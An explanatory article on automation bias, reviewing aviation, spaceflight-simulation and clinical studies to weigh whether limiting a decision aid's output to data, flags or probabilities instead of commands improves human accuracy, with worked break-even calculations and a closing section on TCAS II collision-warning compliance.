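# Restricting what AI tools can say to reduce overreliance in consequential decisions

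## Automation bias and the forms an AI tool's output can take

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Psychologists studying airline cockpits named it in the 1990s, and researchers have since found it among doctors and others who make decisions with a computer's help. The usual remedies are training and warnings. Another proposal is to restrict the tool's output so that it can supply a measurement, a question or a probability but never the decision. The drawback is that a tool worth using is right most of the time, and in those cases the person would do well to copy its decision.

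Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on an aid's output when it is wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary drugs. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants made both kinds of error. They overlooked prescribing mistakes when the software raised no alert, and they acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing mistakes in the same experiment.

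That last result shows why misplaced reliance needs two terms. Overreliance is following a tool when it is wrong, and underreliance is ignoring it when it is right. A safeguard against overreliance can easily increase underreliance, so evaluating one requires two numbers. Tool-right accuracy is how often the aided person decides correctly when the tool is right, and tool-wrong accuracy is how often they decide correctly when it is wrong.

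### The simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment that established the effect in 1999. Its main strength was a comparison group that did the same work without an aid. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on the project. Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes on a desktop simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and indicated which buttons to press. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, missed six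 and gave a wrong direction for six.

The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while the unaided students, who had only their instruments, missed 0.18 (3%). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives these percentages. The NASA report's discussion puts the aided students' accuracy on these events at 65%, but the mean it reports works out to 59%. When the aid gave a wrong direction, the aided students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%), although an instrument they knew to be accurate contradicted it on the same screen. Only one aided student never followed a wrong direction.

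Asked afterwards, the aided students estimated that the aid's directions were about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%. They followed the directions even though they underestimated the aid, so blind faith does not explain their behavior. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both types. This is consistent with a simpler explanation, that people monitor a system less closely when something else is monitoring it too.

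The best-known demonstration of automation bias also shows that people can perform better overall with a good tool, even when it biases them. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. On the 88 events that the aid announced correctly, the averages were 83.03 and 71.85.

Pilots did no better than the students in a related trial. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. During preparation, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down on the basis of the message. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave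 the engine running. They had therefore departed from a standard they endorsed. The article gives no figure for pilots without the alerting system, so it doesn't show how much of the error the system caused.

A follow-up with 144 students suggests that adding a caution to a command does not reduce overreliance on it. Skitka and colleagues added the word "Verify" to every direction for half of the participants, and it made no difference. Neither did a second crew member, nor instructions that participants must check each direction. Teaching people about commission and omission errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but did not change omission errors.

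### How people come to follow a wrong output

Whether a different output would have helped depends on what people did between getting the wrong direction and pressing the button. They may never have looked at the gauges, or they may have seen that the gauges contradicted the computer and trusted the computer instead.

Skitka tried to separate these explanations by removing the need to look for information. Seventy students read a scenario in which an aircraft's computer recommended shutting down engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. The text stated how reliable each source was, and these figures varied across 18 choices. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Students went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people who follow wrong directions in the simulator have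 mostly failed to check the gauges, because students showed no preference for the computer when given both readings. The inference is reasonable, but the written scenario also removed the joystick and the time pressure.

In two later experiments, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid supplied a diagnosis. Participants had to click to see each reading that could confirm or refute it, so the software recorded which ones each participant opened. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

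In the second experiment, 11 of 88 participants accepted the wrong diagnosis. The simulation stopped as soon as each participant had decided, and the experimenters asked what he or she had seen. The answers, set against the click records, point to three routes:

- **Not checking.** Six participants had not opened all the readings needed to test the diagnosis.
- **Looking without taking it in.** Four had opened every necessary reading but could not report them correctly. Three of these remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low.
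- **Discounting.** One participant had opened the readings, could report the contradiction, and followed the aid anyway, without a clear reason.

Eleven people are too few to estimate the proportions precisely, but the first experiment had a similar result. Of the 18 participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings they needed. They also spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas the participants who caught the mistake slowed down. Opening a reading is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked it.

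Changing the tool's output most clearly helps with not checking. If the tool returns a question or only the readings, nobody can finish the task without consulting something else. The output can also show the contradictory reading alongside the answer, roughly as Skitka's scenarios did. Looking without taking it in is harder to prevent. Putting more evidence on the screen will not help a person whose eyes pass over it, but withholding the diagnosis might, because someone with no answer to confirm has to interpret the readings to get one. Removing the verdict also prevents people from discounting the evidence in its favor. Little discounting occurred in this task, perhaps because the readings contradicted the aid unequivocally. A doctor's evidence seldom does that, and discounting may well be more common in medicine.

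Manzey and colleagues also compared forms of output directly, using three groups of 14. When the aid gave only a diagnosis, six participants accepted a wrong one. Seven did so when the aid also listed recommended actions, and five when it carried out the actions once the participant confirmed the plan. In an unaided group of the same size, one person misdiagnosed that fault. Taking away the recommended actions therefore did not detectably reduce commission errors. Groups of 14 could hide a moderate difference, but a stronger reason for caution about concluding that restriction failed is that every version contained the diagnosis, which was the part that was wrong. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, whose 2007 experiment Manzey and colleagues summarise, did find the largest loss of accuracy when a faulty aid recommended a specific decision, and Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with pilots in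 icing conditions supported the same conclusion. The effect of a restriction probably depends on whether it removes the element that people would otherwise copy.

### From raw data to a command

An output schema is the fixed set of fields and values that a tool can return. A schema for a hospital tool might have one field for a probability between 0 and 100 and another for the measurements behind it, with no field for a diagnosis or a treatment. Software can enforce such a schema, so the restriction does not depend on the tool following an instruction. In the simulator, the output included the word "Verify" but still gave the direction. A schema can remove the verdict, meaning an output that states the decision or names the action to take.

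Human-factors researchers have long classified automation by how much of a task it takes over. Manzey and colleagues use a scheme from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a response and carrying it out. Support for a later stage counts as a higher degree of automation. An AI tool's outputs can be roughly ordered in the same way, by how much of the decision they contain.

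In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department with a mild fever, fast breathing and low blood pressure. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would explain these signs and requires prompt antibiotics. A blood clot in the lung could also explain them, but antibiotics would not treat it.

| Form | What the clinician reads | What the clinician still has to do |
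|---|---|---|
| Data | Temperature 38.2 °C, heart rate 112, breathing rate 26, blood pressure 96/58, lactate 3.1 mmol/L | Notice the pattern, think of causes, choose among them, act |
| Flag | Abnormal vital signs: review this patient | Find out what is wrong and act |
| Question | What would explain the low blood pressure and fast breathing? | Answer it and act |
| Probability | Probability of sepsis 70%, based mainly on lactate, blood pressure and breathing rate | Judge whether 70% is enough, and what else it could be |
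| List | Possible causes: sepsis, clot in the lung, heart failure | Choose among the causes and act |
| Recommendation | Sepsis is likely. Consider antibiotics and fluids | Agree or disagree |
| Command | Start antibiotics now | Comply or override |

If she has a clot rather than sepsis, the command and the recommendation are both wrong, and a clinician who follows either makes a commission error. The list still includes the correct diagnosis. The 70% probability isn't wrong, since three in ten patients with such a score do not have sepsis, but a busy reader may treat it as a "yes". The question and the flag prompt the clinician to check on her without supplying an answer. The same underlying model could produce all these outputs, but the schema determines whether its mistake reaches the clinician in a form that can be copied straight into the chart. If she does have sepsis, the command gets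 her antibiotics soonest, while a tired clinician given only the bare data may miss the problem.

The order is only approximate. A probability of 97% is close to a verdict, as is a flag labelled "sepsis alert", and a question can suggest its own answer ("Could this be sepsis?"). People may also be more likely to follow a command simply because it names something to do. In two further scenarios that Skitka ran, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, students favoured whichever source indicated that action was needed, whether that was the computer or the gauges.

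An output schema does not control how people interpret a lack of output, however. A clinician who has come to expect flags may be reassured when the tool returns none for a patient. The 41% of events that the aided students missed in the simulator were all ones for which the aid gave no alert. It is not clear that replacing commands with flags would have prevented any of these misses.

### When a restriction pays

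If a restriction helps when the tool is wrong and hurts when it is right, some arithmetic settles which effect is larger. Let p be the share of cases in which the tool is right. The aided person's overall accuracy is then

Accuracy = p × tool-right accuracy + (1 − p) × tool-wrong accuracy.

Suppose that a restriction lowers tool-right accuracy by L percentage points and raises tool-wrong accuracy by G points. Overall accuracy changes by (1 − p) × G − p × L, which is above zero only if

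G / L > p / (1 − p).

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, which is how many points of accuracy the restriction must gain on cases where the tool is wrong for each point it loses on cases where the tool is right. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. For a tool that is right 60% of the time, it is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

Whether a new schema improves overall accuracy can depend on how often the tool is right. Suppose clinicians decide correctly in 95% of cases when their tool is right and in 40% when it is wrong, and a new schema changes these figures to 92% and 60%. That is a loss of 3 points and a gain of 20, so G/L is about 6.7. In a hospital whose tool is right in 60% of cases, overall accuracy rises from 73% to 79.2%, but where the tool is right in 90% of cases, it falls from 89.5% to 88.8%.

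In an experiment where the tool is wrong in half of the cases, the ratio is 1. A restriction that improves decisions overall in that experiment may make them worse in a clinic where the tool errs one time in ten. Restrictions also become much harder to justify as tools improve, because the ratio reaches 99 when a tool is 99% accurate.

The simulator data allow a calculation if having no aid is treated as the most severe restriction possible. Removing the aid would have cut tool-right accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%, a loss of 12.7 points before rounding. It would have raised tool-wrong accuracy, over the six silent events and the six wrong directions together, from 47% to 98.5%, a gain of 51.5 points. (The totals in Skitka add up only if the unaided students are credited with all six events where the aid misdirected the others, which is fair because they had no direction to follow.) The ratio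 of gain to loss, G/L, is therefore about 4.1. Because the aid was right on 88 of 100 events, the ratio would have had to exceed 7.3 for removing the aid to improve overall accuracy. With these accuracies, the students would have been better off unaided only if the aid had been right less than about 80% of the time.

The capsule experiment found a similar ratio of losses to gains. On the faults the aid diagnosed correctly, aided participants were right nearly every time and unaided participants about 91% of the time. On the one fault it misdiagnosed, 57% of aided participants and 93% of unaided participants were right. The aid therefore lowered accuracy when it was wrong by roughly 4 times as much as it raised accuracy when it was right. But it was right on 18 of the 19 faults, so the gains outweighed the losses overall. Because the loss was measured on a single fault, the agreement between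 the two studies may be luck.

All of this counts every error as equally bad, which is rarely true where the decision matters. Let an error in a tool-wrong case cost k times as much as an error in a tool-right case. The condition becomes

G / L > p / ((1 − p) × k).

When k is 3, the ratio for the 90% tool falls from 9 to 3, and the schema that lowered accuracy in the example becomes worth using. In the simulator, working without the aid would have been better once k passed 1.8.

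k can be below 1. Suppose that missing a case of sepsis is ten times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics, and that nine in ten of the tool's alarms are correct. A clinician who follows a false alarm gives unnecessary antibiotics, while one who disregards a true alarm misses sepsis, so k is one tenth and the break-even ratio is 90. For patients without an alarm, the harms are reversed. Trusting the tool when it is wrong means missing sepsis, so k is 10, and if the tool is right about nine in ten of these patients, the ratio is only 0.9. In such a hospital, weakening the alarms would be very hard to justify, but almost anything that made clinicians look harder at unflagged patients would be worthwhile. Most proposals to restrict outputs concentrate on what the tool displays, so they mainly affect the alarms, where restriction is harder to justify.

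### How well established the bias is for present AI systems

The simulator aid displayed scripted messages, whereas newer AI tools can discuss a case in fluent prose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation bias persists with these tools in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. They treat the older findings from aviation and monitoring as settled and cite evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They give most detail on a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting them took extra effort and when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. The effect of effort is consistent with the capsule experiment, in which some people did not open the readings.

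*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used a current language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports, citing Heudel and colleagues, that the bias is most pronounced in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and where the interface encourages people to accept the output by default, which is the only one of these conditions that a designer controls.

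The evidence that the bias exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size. Bengio and colleagues find that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They also warn that people often delegate work to AI for convenience, so measures that force them to work without it may lose the benefits and meet resistance. Researchers have little access to records of how people use these systems in practice, and few studies have followed the same users for long.

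## Cockpit displays that show the situation instead of the manoeuvre

A status display shows a pilot what is happening, and a command display shows what to do about it. Replacing a command display with a status display is one of the mildest ways to take a verdict out of a tool's output, and cockpit researchers have tested it directly. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. On this view, the more of a task an aid takes over, the more it helps when it is right and the more it hurts when it is wrong. Pilots who get a status display instead of a command display should therefore perform somewhat worse on ordinary flights but better when the aid fails.

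### Ice on the wing and ice on the tail

Ice can stall an aircraft's wing or its tail, and the remedy for one makes the other worse. A wing stalls and loses lift when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The pilot recovers by pushing the nose down, which trades height for speed. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a NASA study in which fewer than half of 40 newly hired airline pilots recovered from an upset caused by icing. The researchers identified nose-down input as a primary factor in the successful recoveries.

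A tail stall requires the opposite response to a wing stall. AOPA, an association of US aircraft owners and pilots, explains that the tailplane pushes downwards, so a stall there lets the tail rise and the nose drop suddenly. The pilot then has to pull the nose up, because pushing it down would steepen the dive.

Pilots often have little evidence about which surface has iced. According to the US aviation regulator's circular *AC 91-51A* (FAA, 1996), ice can form on the tail, which the pilot cannot readily see, before it forms on the wings. Yet in a survey reported in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), 93% of the 386 regional airline pilots who responded said they relied mainly on looking for ice. Bragg's group was developing a system to infer from the aircraft's behaviour how ice was affecting it. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two ways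 of showing pilots this kind of information.

Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tail and four had none. The simulator reproduced physical symptoms of icing, such as shaking in the airframe or the controls. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The displays were right 70% of the time.

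Pilots did better with either display than with no aid when its information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information did the most harm when it came as a command, and when the pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing.

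The status display probably failed because it left out the manoeuvre but still gave the diagnosis, as the aids in Manzey's capsule experiment did. The ice could be on the wing or the tail, and each had a standard response, so a pilot who read "tail" had little left to decide. The command display may have done more harm because an instruction to pull back contains no claim about the aircraft to test, which made it harder to check. A pilot who reads "tail" can compare that with what the aircraft is doing, since a tail stall tends to shake the controls and a wing stall tends to shake the whole airframe.

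An error in this experiment meant a stall whether the aid was right or wrong, so the break-even ratio needs no weighting. Compared with having no aid, pilots stalled 12 percentage points less often when the aid was right and 59 points more often when it was wrong. The harm from a wrong aid was therefore 4.9 times the benefit from a correct one, while the break-even ratio for an aid that is right 70% of the time is only 2.3. Pilots with such an aid would stall in about 39% of cases, against 30% without it. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to benefit from it, which is close to the roughly 80% implied by the student simulator experiment.

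These stall rates do not separate the two displays, however. They show that an aid that was 70% accurate did more harm than good, but not how many stalls switching from command to status displays prevented, or whether commands had any advantage when they were right. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But if commands help more when they are right, they could be the better choice even with an aid well short of perfect. A comparison of 18 aided pilots cannot show how reliable the aid would need to be.

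Later icing studies addressed other questions. *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection* describes a NASA test in which 29 pilots flew with or without added icing cues and alerts. Sarter's group later tested an aid that displayed its own confidence.

### One route or all the workable ones

A constraint-based display leaves out more than a status display like the icing one. It shows the limits that any acceptable action must stay within, and the user chooses the action. Designers also call such displays ecological, because they depict the environment the user works in. The limits can be physical, such as bad weather, or procedural, such as a minimum altitude. *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) compared a constraint-based display with one that suggested a single route. The same calculation produced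 both outputs, so the experiment came close to changing only the output schema.

The pilots had to fly to a series of targets without entering circular areas of bad weather. The software laid a grid of 201 by 101 points over the area between the helicopter and the next target, and treated each point as a possible place to turn. For each point, it plotted a route straight from the helicopter to the point and then straight to the target. It labelled the point safe or unsafe, depending on whether the route entered bad weather, and calculated how much longer the route was than the direct line.

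The suggested-route display picked the safe turning point that added the least distance, drew the route through it and printed the distance. The route map instead highlighted the whole area of safe turning points and overlaid curves showing which points would add 1, 2, 3 and 4 km. Each curve is an ellipse, because the total distance from the helicopter to the target is the same through every point on it. If the target is 10 km away, a route that turns halfway and adds 1 km has two legs of 5.5 km, so its turning point lies about 2.3 km to one side of the direct line. Pilots could select a turning point by aiming the helicopter's nose at it and holding a button. A baseline display showed only the weather, the targets and the direct line.

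Eight helicopter pilots flew two courses with each display. Both courses began with an ordinary leg, followed by one that the software could not handle properly. On the first course, the shortest route ran through a gap between two areas of bad weather and needed two turns, but the software considered only routes with one turn. On the second, a new area of bad weather appeared on the screen, but the software left it out of its calculation and suggested a route straight through it. The new area always made it shorter to go round the other side.

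| What pilots got right | Baseline | Suggested route | Route map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flew through the gap | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Took the shorter way round the new weather | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Total for the unusual situations | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Predicted whether fuel would last the whole course (course with the gap) | 10 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

The suggestion misled pilots in a different way on each course. At the gap, nothing on the screen contradicted it. The suggested route was safe, only longer than necessary, and most pilots who took it did not realise that they had missed anything. One who did realise asked mid-flight, "Why did I fly this way around?" On the course with the new weather, the error was obvious, and nobody followed the line into the weather. But half of the pilots still kept to the suggested side and added a detour, even though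 they had recognised that the advice was wrong.

That choice affected fuel use. On the leg with the new weather, three of seven pilots with the suggested route predicted that they could reach the target and then ran out of fuel. All three had gone the longer way round. One pilot made the same error with the route map, and none did with the baseline display. The researchers excluded an eighth pilot's fuel predictions because of trouble with the controls.

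Eight pilots is a very small sample. The difference at the gap passes the strict significance threshold that Friesen and colleagues set to allow for multiple comparisons, but the differences at the new weather and in fuel errors do not. The headline result of 6 out of 16 therefore depends mostly on the gap, where following the tool lengthened the route but did not endanger anyone.

The experiment gives good reason to withhold the suggested route, but hardly any to supply the route map. In the unusual situations, pilots did as well with the plain baseline display as with the map. In ordinary conditions, pilots who used the map chose well on every leg, but their performance did not differ significantly from the baseline, and their predictions about fuel for the whole course were, if anything, worse. The suggested-route display printed the extra distance for every leg, whereas the map gave only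 one ellipse for each later leg, showing how far the remaining fuel would stretch. The pilot had to judge whether that was enough to get round the weather.

Pilots did rate the map as more helpful for planning than the baseline, but they found it hard to learn, and one complained that "you must calculate and do too much." Some tried out turning points on both sides of an obstacle, while others never set one. More training might have helped, since everyone already knew how to read an ordinary navigation display. The group's earlier experiment, in which 12 pilots avoided obstacles at low altitude, offers no stronger support, because neither an advisory nor a constraint-based display significantly changed objective performance.

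In *Understanding the Use of Automation in Helicopters*, Friesen (2023) proposes that giving pilots information instead of decisions increases both their workload and their resilience to unexpected events. In the navigation experiment, giving information improved resilience only when compared with suggesting a route, and workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays.

The map may have worsened pilots' decisions on ordinary legs more than the table shows. The measured loss in route choice was zero, and if that were the true loss, the restriction would be worthwhile however reliable the tool was. But 16 good choices are weak evidence that pilots with the map never choose badly. If they really chose badly on 17% of ordinary legs, they would still make 16 good choices in a row about one time in twenty. With a loss of 17 points, the 50-point gain in the unusual situations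 would justify the map only if the tool were right less than about 75% of the time.

### What pilots examine when they have no suggestion

In an older study with more pilots, *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to think aloud as they worked through four cases in which storms disrupted a planned route. Ten pilots could only sketch routes by clicking on waypoints, and the computer then filled in altitudes, fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also proposed a route as soon as each case opened.

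In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the software treated the weather forecast as certain and, with its default settings, proposed a risky eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. One of the ten sketching pilots chose this route, compared with three of the ten who could request a suggestion and four of the ten who received one automatically. This order is consistent with suggestions misleading people, but with groups this small, the difference between one and four could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.3).

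Nine of the ten pilots who received automatic suggestions also worked out a different kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several plotted a better route to the west but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence along its last third. They then went back to the computer's route without considering how the storms on either side of it might develop. They held the alternative to a standard they did not apply to the suggestion. Layton and colleagues argue that "overreliance" is too shallow a label to guide the design of such a system. At the least, the word covers more than blind acceptance, and just making pilots consider another option would not have solved this problem.

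The first case shows how withholding a suggestion can lead people to examine the evidence. All 30 pilots went north of a storm. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 accepted one that passed close to the storm's edge, whereas six of the ten who sketched their own routes kept farther away. To choose their next waypoint, the sketching pilots had to zoom in on the part of the map where the shorter path ran near the forecast storm, which led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The others mostly approved the whole route while looking at a national map. Either course was reasonable that day, so the case shows that the pilots examined different things, not that any of them made a mistake.

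Sketching led some pilots to choose worse routes when the computer was right. In the second case, pilots flying from Oakland to Joliet could pass a storm to the north, with tailwinds, or to the south, against headwinds. All ten pilots with an automatic suggestion went north, as did nine of the ten who could request one, but only six of the sketching pilots did. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots had never looked at the wind display. In the Texas case, another sketching pilot flew east around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route required. Sketching also didn't always prevent the dangerous choice. The one sketching pilot who took the route between the thunderstorms chose the best-looking next waypoint each time and never compared east with west.

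Whether sketching is better than automatic suggestions depends on how serious each error is. In the second and third cases, sketching did 40 points worse when the computer was right and 30 points better when it was wrong. If the errors were equally bad, sketching would be better only with a computer that was right less than 43% of the time. But one error caused an eight-minute delay, and the other took an aircraft between severe thunderstorms. With a computer that is right 90% of the time, sketching is better if the thunderstorm error is more than 12 times as bad as the delay. Most passengers would probably put it far higher, but the threshold is a crude estimate because it rests on a single case of each kind.

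### Which display pilots want

The helicopter pilots preferred the display that harmed their decisions. On ordinary flight legs, they felt about equally confident with all three displays. When new weather appeared, their confidence in the suggested route stayed steady while their confidence in the baseline display tended to fall, even though the baseline information was still correct and the suggested route visibly crossed a storm.

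The pilots probably preferred this display because it was convenient. A helicopter pilot usually has both hands on the controls and little attention to spare, and even a flawed route offers a starting point. Ignorance of the gap must also have contributed, because a pilot who never notices it has no reason to blame the display for hiding it. Friesen describes advisory automation as giving "the illusion of improved decision-making support", whatever the quality of the advice. A manufacturer that let these eight pilots choose which display to install would have ended up with the one that produced the worst routes.

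However, pilots do not always prefer recommendations. In *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), 32 professional pilots chose an alternative airport after an emergency or other problem made their destination unreachable. One version of the software ranked the nearby airports and marked up to three as recommendations. Another made no recommendations but highlighted possible problems at each airport, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. A combined version gave the highlights during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency, and a baseline version had no AI.

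The pilots accepted continuous highlights better than recommendations, and the highlights led them to think more about matters outside the software's limits. The combined version produced faster decisions. Zhang and colleagues had also predicted that continuous support would reduce overreliance, but they do not list this among their main findings, so their study is better evidence about speed and acceptance than about what happens when the tool is wrong. It also suggests that the helicopter pilots may have disliked the effort of using the route map more than the lack of a recommendation. Coloured warnings in a table take little effort to read, especially in the quiet part of a flight, whereas the helicopter pilots had to interpret the route map while flying by hand.

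Lack of time is also why Bragg and colleagues make an exception for commands. They suggest that a command display may be better when a pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, even if it sometimes leads to the wrong action. They favour a status display when there is time to think or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. Icing on a landing approach can meet a condition for each display, because the pilot has seconds to react and the wrong response can crash the aircraft.

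## Collision warnings that tell the pilot what to do

Pilots have even less time to respond to an impending collision than to ice. Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, to help them avoid one. Its designers limited its output to 14 spoken messages, most of them commands such as "Climb, climb", and matching symbols on the cockpit displays. No message gives a reason or a probability. The main danger is that a pilot will ignore a correct command, so TCAS II is a test case for underreliance.

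### From "Traffic, traffic" to "Climb, climb"

TCAS II works independently of air traffic control. It sends out radio signals and uses the replies from nearby aircraft's transponders to work out each aircraft's distance, direction and altitude. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the approximate time until the two aircraft are closest, and a similar calculation gives the time until they reach the same altitude. TCAS II issues an alert only when both times are short. When the aircraft are converging slowly, it uses fixed distance thresholds instead.

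According to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), pilots flying between 20,000 and 42,000 feet get a traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") 48 seconds before the closest approach and a resolution advisory (such as "Climb, climb") 35 seconds before it. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each would trigger the first when they were about 12.8 nautical miles apart and the second at about 9.3. The thresholds fall to 25 and 15 seconds near the ground, and below 1,000 feet the system gives no resolution advisories.

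A traffic advisory works like a status display. Pilots should look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre, but the FAA advises them not to leave their assigned path based on the advisory alone. The direction shown on the display is too inaccurate to manoeuvre by, and a distant aircraft's angle can mislead a pilot about whether it is climbing.

To select a resolution advisory, the software projects both flight paths and compares how much separation climbing and descending would produce. It avoids sending the aircraft through the other's altitude if it can, and it picks the mildest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. "Climb, climb" normally means climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. The display marks the vertical speeds to fly in green and those to avoid in red. The software assumes the pilot will start to respond within five seconds. It keeps checking the result, and it can strengthen,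 weaken or reverse the command until it announces "Clear of conflict".

When both aircraft have TCAS II, the first to detect the threat transmits the direction it has chosen, and the second rules out that direction for itself. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address switches.

The system never commands a turn, because it measures altitude much better than direction. Modern transponders report altitude in steps of 25 feet, but an aircraft converging at a right angle can appear on the display to be converging at 45 degrees. The designers therefore restricted the output too, leaving out commands that the data could not support.

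The FAA wants pilots to respond to a resolution advisory with an "instinctive, immediate reaction", even if a controller has just told them to do something else. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or high ground take priority over the advisory. Pilots may also decline to follow it if complying would endanger their own aircraft, or if they are certain that they can see the aircraft that triggered the advisory and that it poses no danger. But they should not manoeuvre in the opposite direction because a controller tells them to, since the other crew may be following the matching advisory.

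### A vague command that pilots got wrong

Version 7.0 of TCAS II, which Europe adopted in 2000, included the message "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but the wording didn't include that, and pilots had to read the direction and amount of the change from the display.

Some pilots did the reverse. In a bulletin from Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, Drozdowski reports that monitoring found up to 23 wrong responses to this message a year. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus pilot who was climbing to 26,000 feet, heard the message and climbed much faster, which led to a near-collision. *Wrong reaction to "Adjust Vertical Speed" RAs* describes similar events in which the aircraft stayed apart vertically because the other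 crew followed a "Climb" or "Descend" command. *Misinterpretation of ACAS Resolution Advisory (RA) Aural Annunciation Messages* (2009), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), attributes the errors to pilots misinterpreting both the spoken message and the display.

Version 7.1 replaced the message with "Level off, level off". According to SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2022), an entry in an online aviation-safety reference, pilots must promptly stop climbing or descending, without waiting for the next standard altitude. The new command is cruder than the old one, which sometimes let pilots keep climbing at up to 2,000 feet per minute. The designers accepted some unnecessarily large corrections to get a message that was harder to misunderstand. The European Union set installation deadlines of March 2012 for new aircraft and December 2015 for older ones, according to IFALPA's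 *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a leaflet from the international pilots' association.

Giving pilots more direction was a sensible remedy, but its effect is hard to measure. The figure of 23 errors a year is reported without the number of times pilots heard the message, so there is no error rate to compare with the new wording. The change also did not eliminate the problem. The ACAS II Bulletin's *Level Off RA not followed* (2022) describes a crew with version 7.1 who flew the opposite way. The old message was also already a command, but it left out the most important word. Its failure is a reason to avoid incomplete commands, but it is little evidence of whether pilots would have done better with no command.

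### How often pilots comply

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. When TCAS II issues a resolution advisory, the aircraft's transponder reports it to the ground, so the researchers could compare each advisory with what the aircraft did next. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, but left 144 unclassified because the radar messages lacked enough detail.

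Their first method compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the required speed. By this measure, pilots followed only 38% of the advisories and flew in the opposite direction for 34%. After other experts questioned the method, the researchers added a second one that accounted for the aircraft's motion when the command came and how quickly a pilot could change it.

| Response | First method, after 8 seconds | First method, after 12 seconds | Revised method, after 8 seconds |
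|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% |

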